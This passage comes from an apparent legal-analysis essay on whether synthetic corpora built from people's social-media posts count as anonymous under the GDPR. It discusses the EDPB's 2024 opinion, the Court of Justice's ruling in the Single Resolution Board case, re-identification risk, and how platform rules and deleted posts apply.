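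Regulators applying this test ask whether someone can single out one person's record, link records about the same person, or infer something about a person. These questions come from a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory group of data protection authorities. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that a table can't be anonymous if an attacker can reconstruct real records from it, because the attacker can then single people out and link their records.

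The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, applied the test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. According to the EDPB (2024), authorities must assess each model case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the training subjects' personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Extraction includes probabilistic extraction, so an attacker doesn't need to be certain. The law firm Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that authorities should consider the 2014 opinion when they assess extraction.

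The Board's opinion covers models, including a fine-tuned generator that a publisher puts online. It also matters for a synthetic corpus, which is a collection of the generator's answers to queries. If those answers reveal personal data, the publisher can hardly call the generator anonymous.

### What the Court decided in 2025

The Court's case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each had a random code in place of a name, and only the agency could match codes to people. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

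The Court decided that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses them, so an authority need not also analyse their content, purpose and effect. Most social media posts express a view, and a paraphrase that keeps the view probably keeps this link. A post invented by a generator is harder to classify, and the Court had no reason to consider one.

Second, coded data isn't always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal for the agency, which held the key, but might not be for Deloitte if it could not identify the writers, even by cross-checking with other information. The Court regards a means of identification as unlikely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant, because the law forbids it or it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. But if a publisher passes data to people who have reasonable means of identifying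 someone, the data is personal for them and, indirectly, for the publisher.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the agency's duty to tell people which recipients would get their data applied when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify the writers. The agency had collected the comments directly from the people who wrote them, though, so a researcher who gathers posts from a platform may have different duties.

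The Court sent the case back to a lower court, and both sides then withdrew it, as Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court* reports. So no court made a final ruling on whether Deloitte could have identified the writers, but the Court's interpretation stands.

The law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Their text would also let developers rely on a "legitimate interest" to train AI models on personal data without consent (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). That would make it easier to justify training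 a generator on people's posts, but it wouldn't make the output anonymous. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

### A corpus with a 20% re-identification rate

Suppose a publisher releases 1,000 synthetic posts based on the writing of 132 people, without account labels. In the publisher's own test, an attacker names the right person for 200 posts. That 20% success rate is close to what Tari and Iamnitchi measured for influencers, where always naming the busiest account would succeed about 5% of the time.

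The publisher could argue that the corpus is anonymous because four out of five accusations are wrong and nobody can tell which ones. The test also favoured the attacker by supplying a complete list of candidates. An outsider who had to search a whole platform would make many more false accusations. On this view, the effort is out of proportion to such unreliable results, so the risk is insignificant.

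One argument against treating a public corpus as anonymous is that anyone can download it, including people who have already collected the source users' posts. Under the Court's reasoning about passing data on to others, the publisher would have to show that none of these people has a reasonable means of identification. The attack needs only public posts, a free language model and some computing time. Technological developments also count under the law, and an attacker who trained on machine-written imitations would probably exceed the 20%. It makes no difference that the posts were public, because the legal definition doesn't require personal data to be secret.

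The strongest argument on either side depends on how often the attacker is right when most confident, which the overall accuracy of 20% does not show. If accuracy is 20% at every level of confidence, the attacker never has good reason to believe an accusation. But the same 200 correct answers out of 1,000 could include 90 of the 100 accusations the attacker is surest of, and 110 of the other 900. The attacker could then be 90% confident in each of those 100 accusations. This is realistic, because the 2012 attack on blogs became far more accurate when it could leave some cases unanswered.

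The Court has not set a percentage for "insignificant". With confident accusations like these, the publisher's claim of anonymity would be very hard to defend. If accuracy stayed near 20% even for the attacker's surest guesses, the publisher could argue that the data is anonymous, though an authority could still point to probabilistic extraction. Account labels would make the claim much weaker, because they let an attacker pool posts and make each synthetic account a record that singles out one person. To answer the question about inference, the publisher would also need to compare the results with those for people whose posts it left out, as Anonymeter does for tables.

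Restricting access may help more than further rewriting. If the publisher lets only vetted researchers use the corpus, on secure machines without internet access, the researchers may have no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The corpus could then be anonymous for them, as the comments might have been for Deloitte. It would probably remain personal data for a publisher who keeps a file linking synthetic posts to their sources.

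### Platform rules and deleted posts

Most platforms let researchers share only post identifiers. Tari and Iamnitchi add that collecting the posts again can favour new or popular content, so the second dataset may differ from the first even if nobody has deleted anything. But the rule does protect authors, because a post they delete will be missing from any copy of the dataset collected afterwards. A synthetic corpus removes this protection, since its text stays available even after the author deletes the original post.

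A platform's terms determine whether its rules also cover synthetic versions of posts. A one-to-one paraphrase is much closer to the collected content than a new post from a generator trained on thousands of accounts, so a publisher of paraphrases has more reason to ask the platform first. The platform's permission wouldn't settle whether the corpus is anonymous.

The publisher's legal duties to someone who deletes a post depend on whether the corpus is anonymous. If it is, data protection rules don't apply. If it isn't, the person may ask the publisher to erase their data, and the request could cover the synthetic version as well as the stored original. But deleting a post doesn't send the publisher a request, and most people will never know that their posts were in the collection.

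Shortly before generating the corpus and again before releasing it, the publisher can still check for source posts that are no longer online and drop them. If the corpus was made by rewriting posts, this means deleting the matching synthetic posts. If the generator was fine-tuned on the source posts, the publisher has to train it again without the dropped ones.

Honouring deletions after the release is harder. The publisher needs a file linking each synthetic post to its source, which means the corpus is still personal data in the publisher's hands, and a leak of that file would expose everyone. If the publisher issues a corrected version, anyone who kept the first can compare the two and see which synthetic posts were removed because their source authors wanted to be forgotten. Regenerating the whole corpus for each new version would hide the removals better, but it would also give attackers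 a second set of synthetic posts about everyone who remains.
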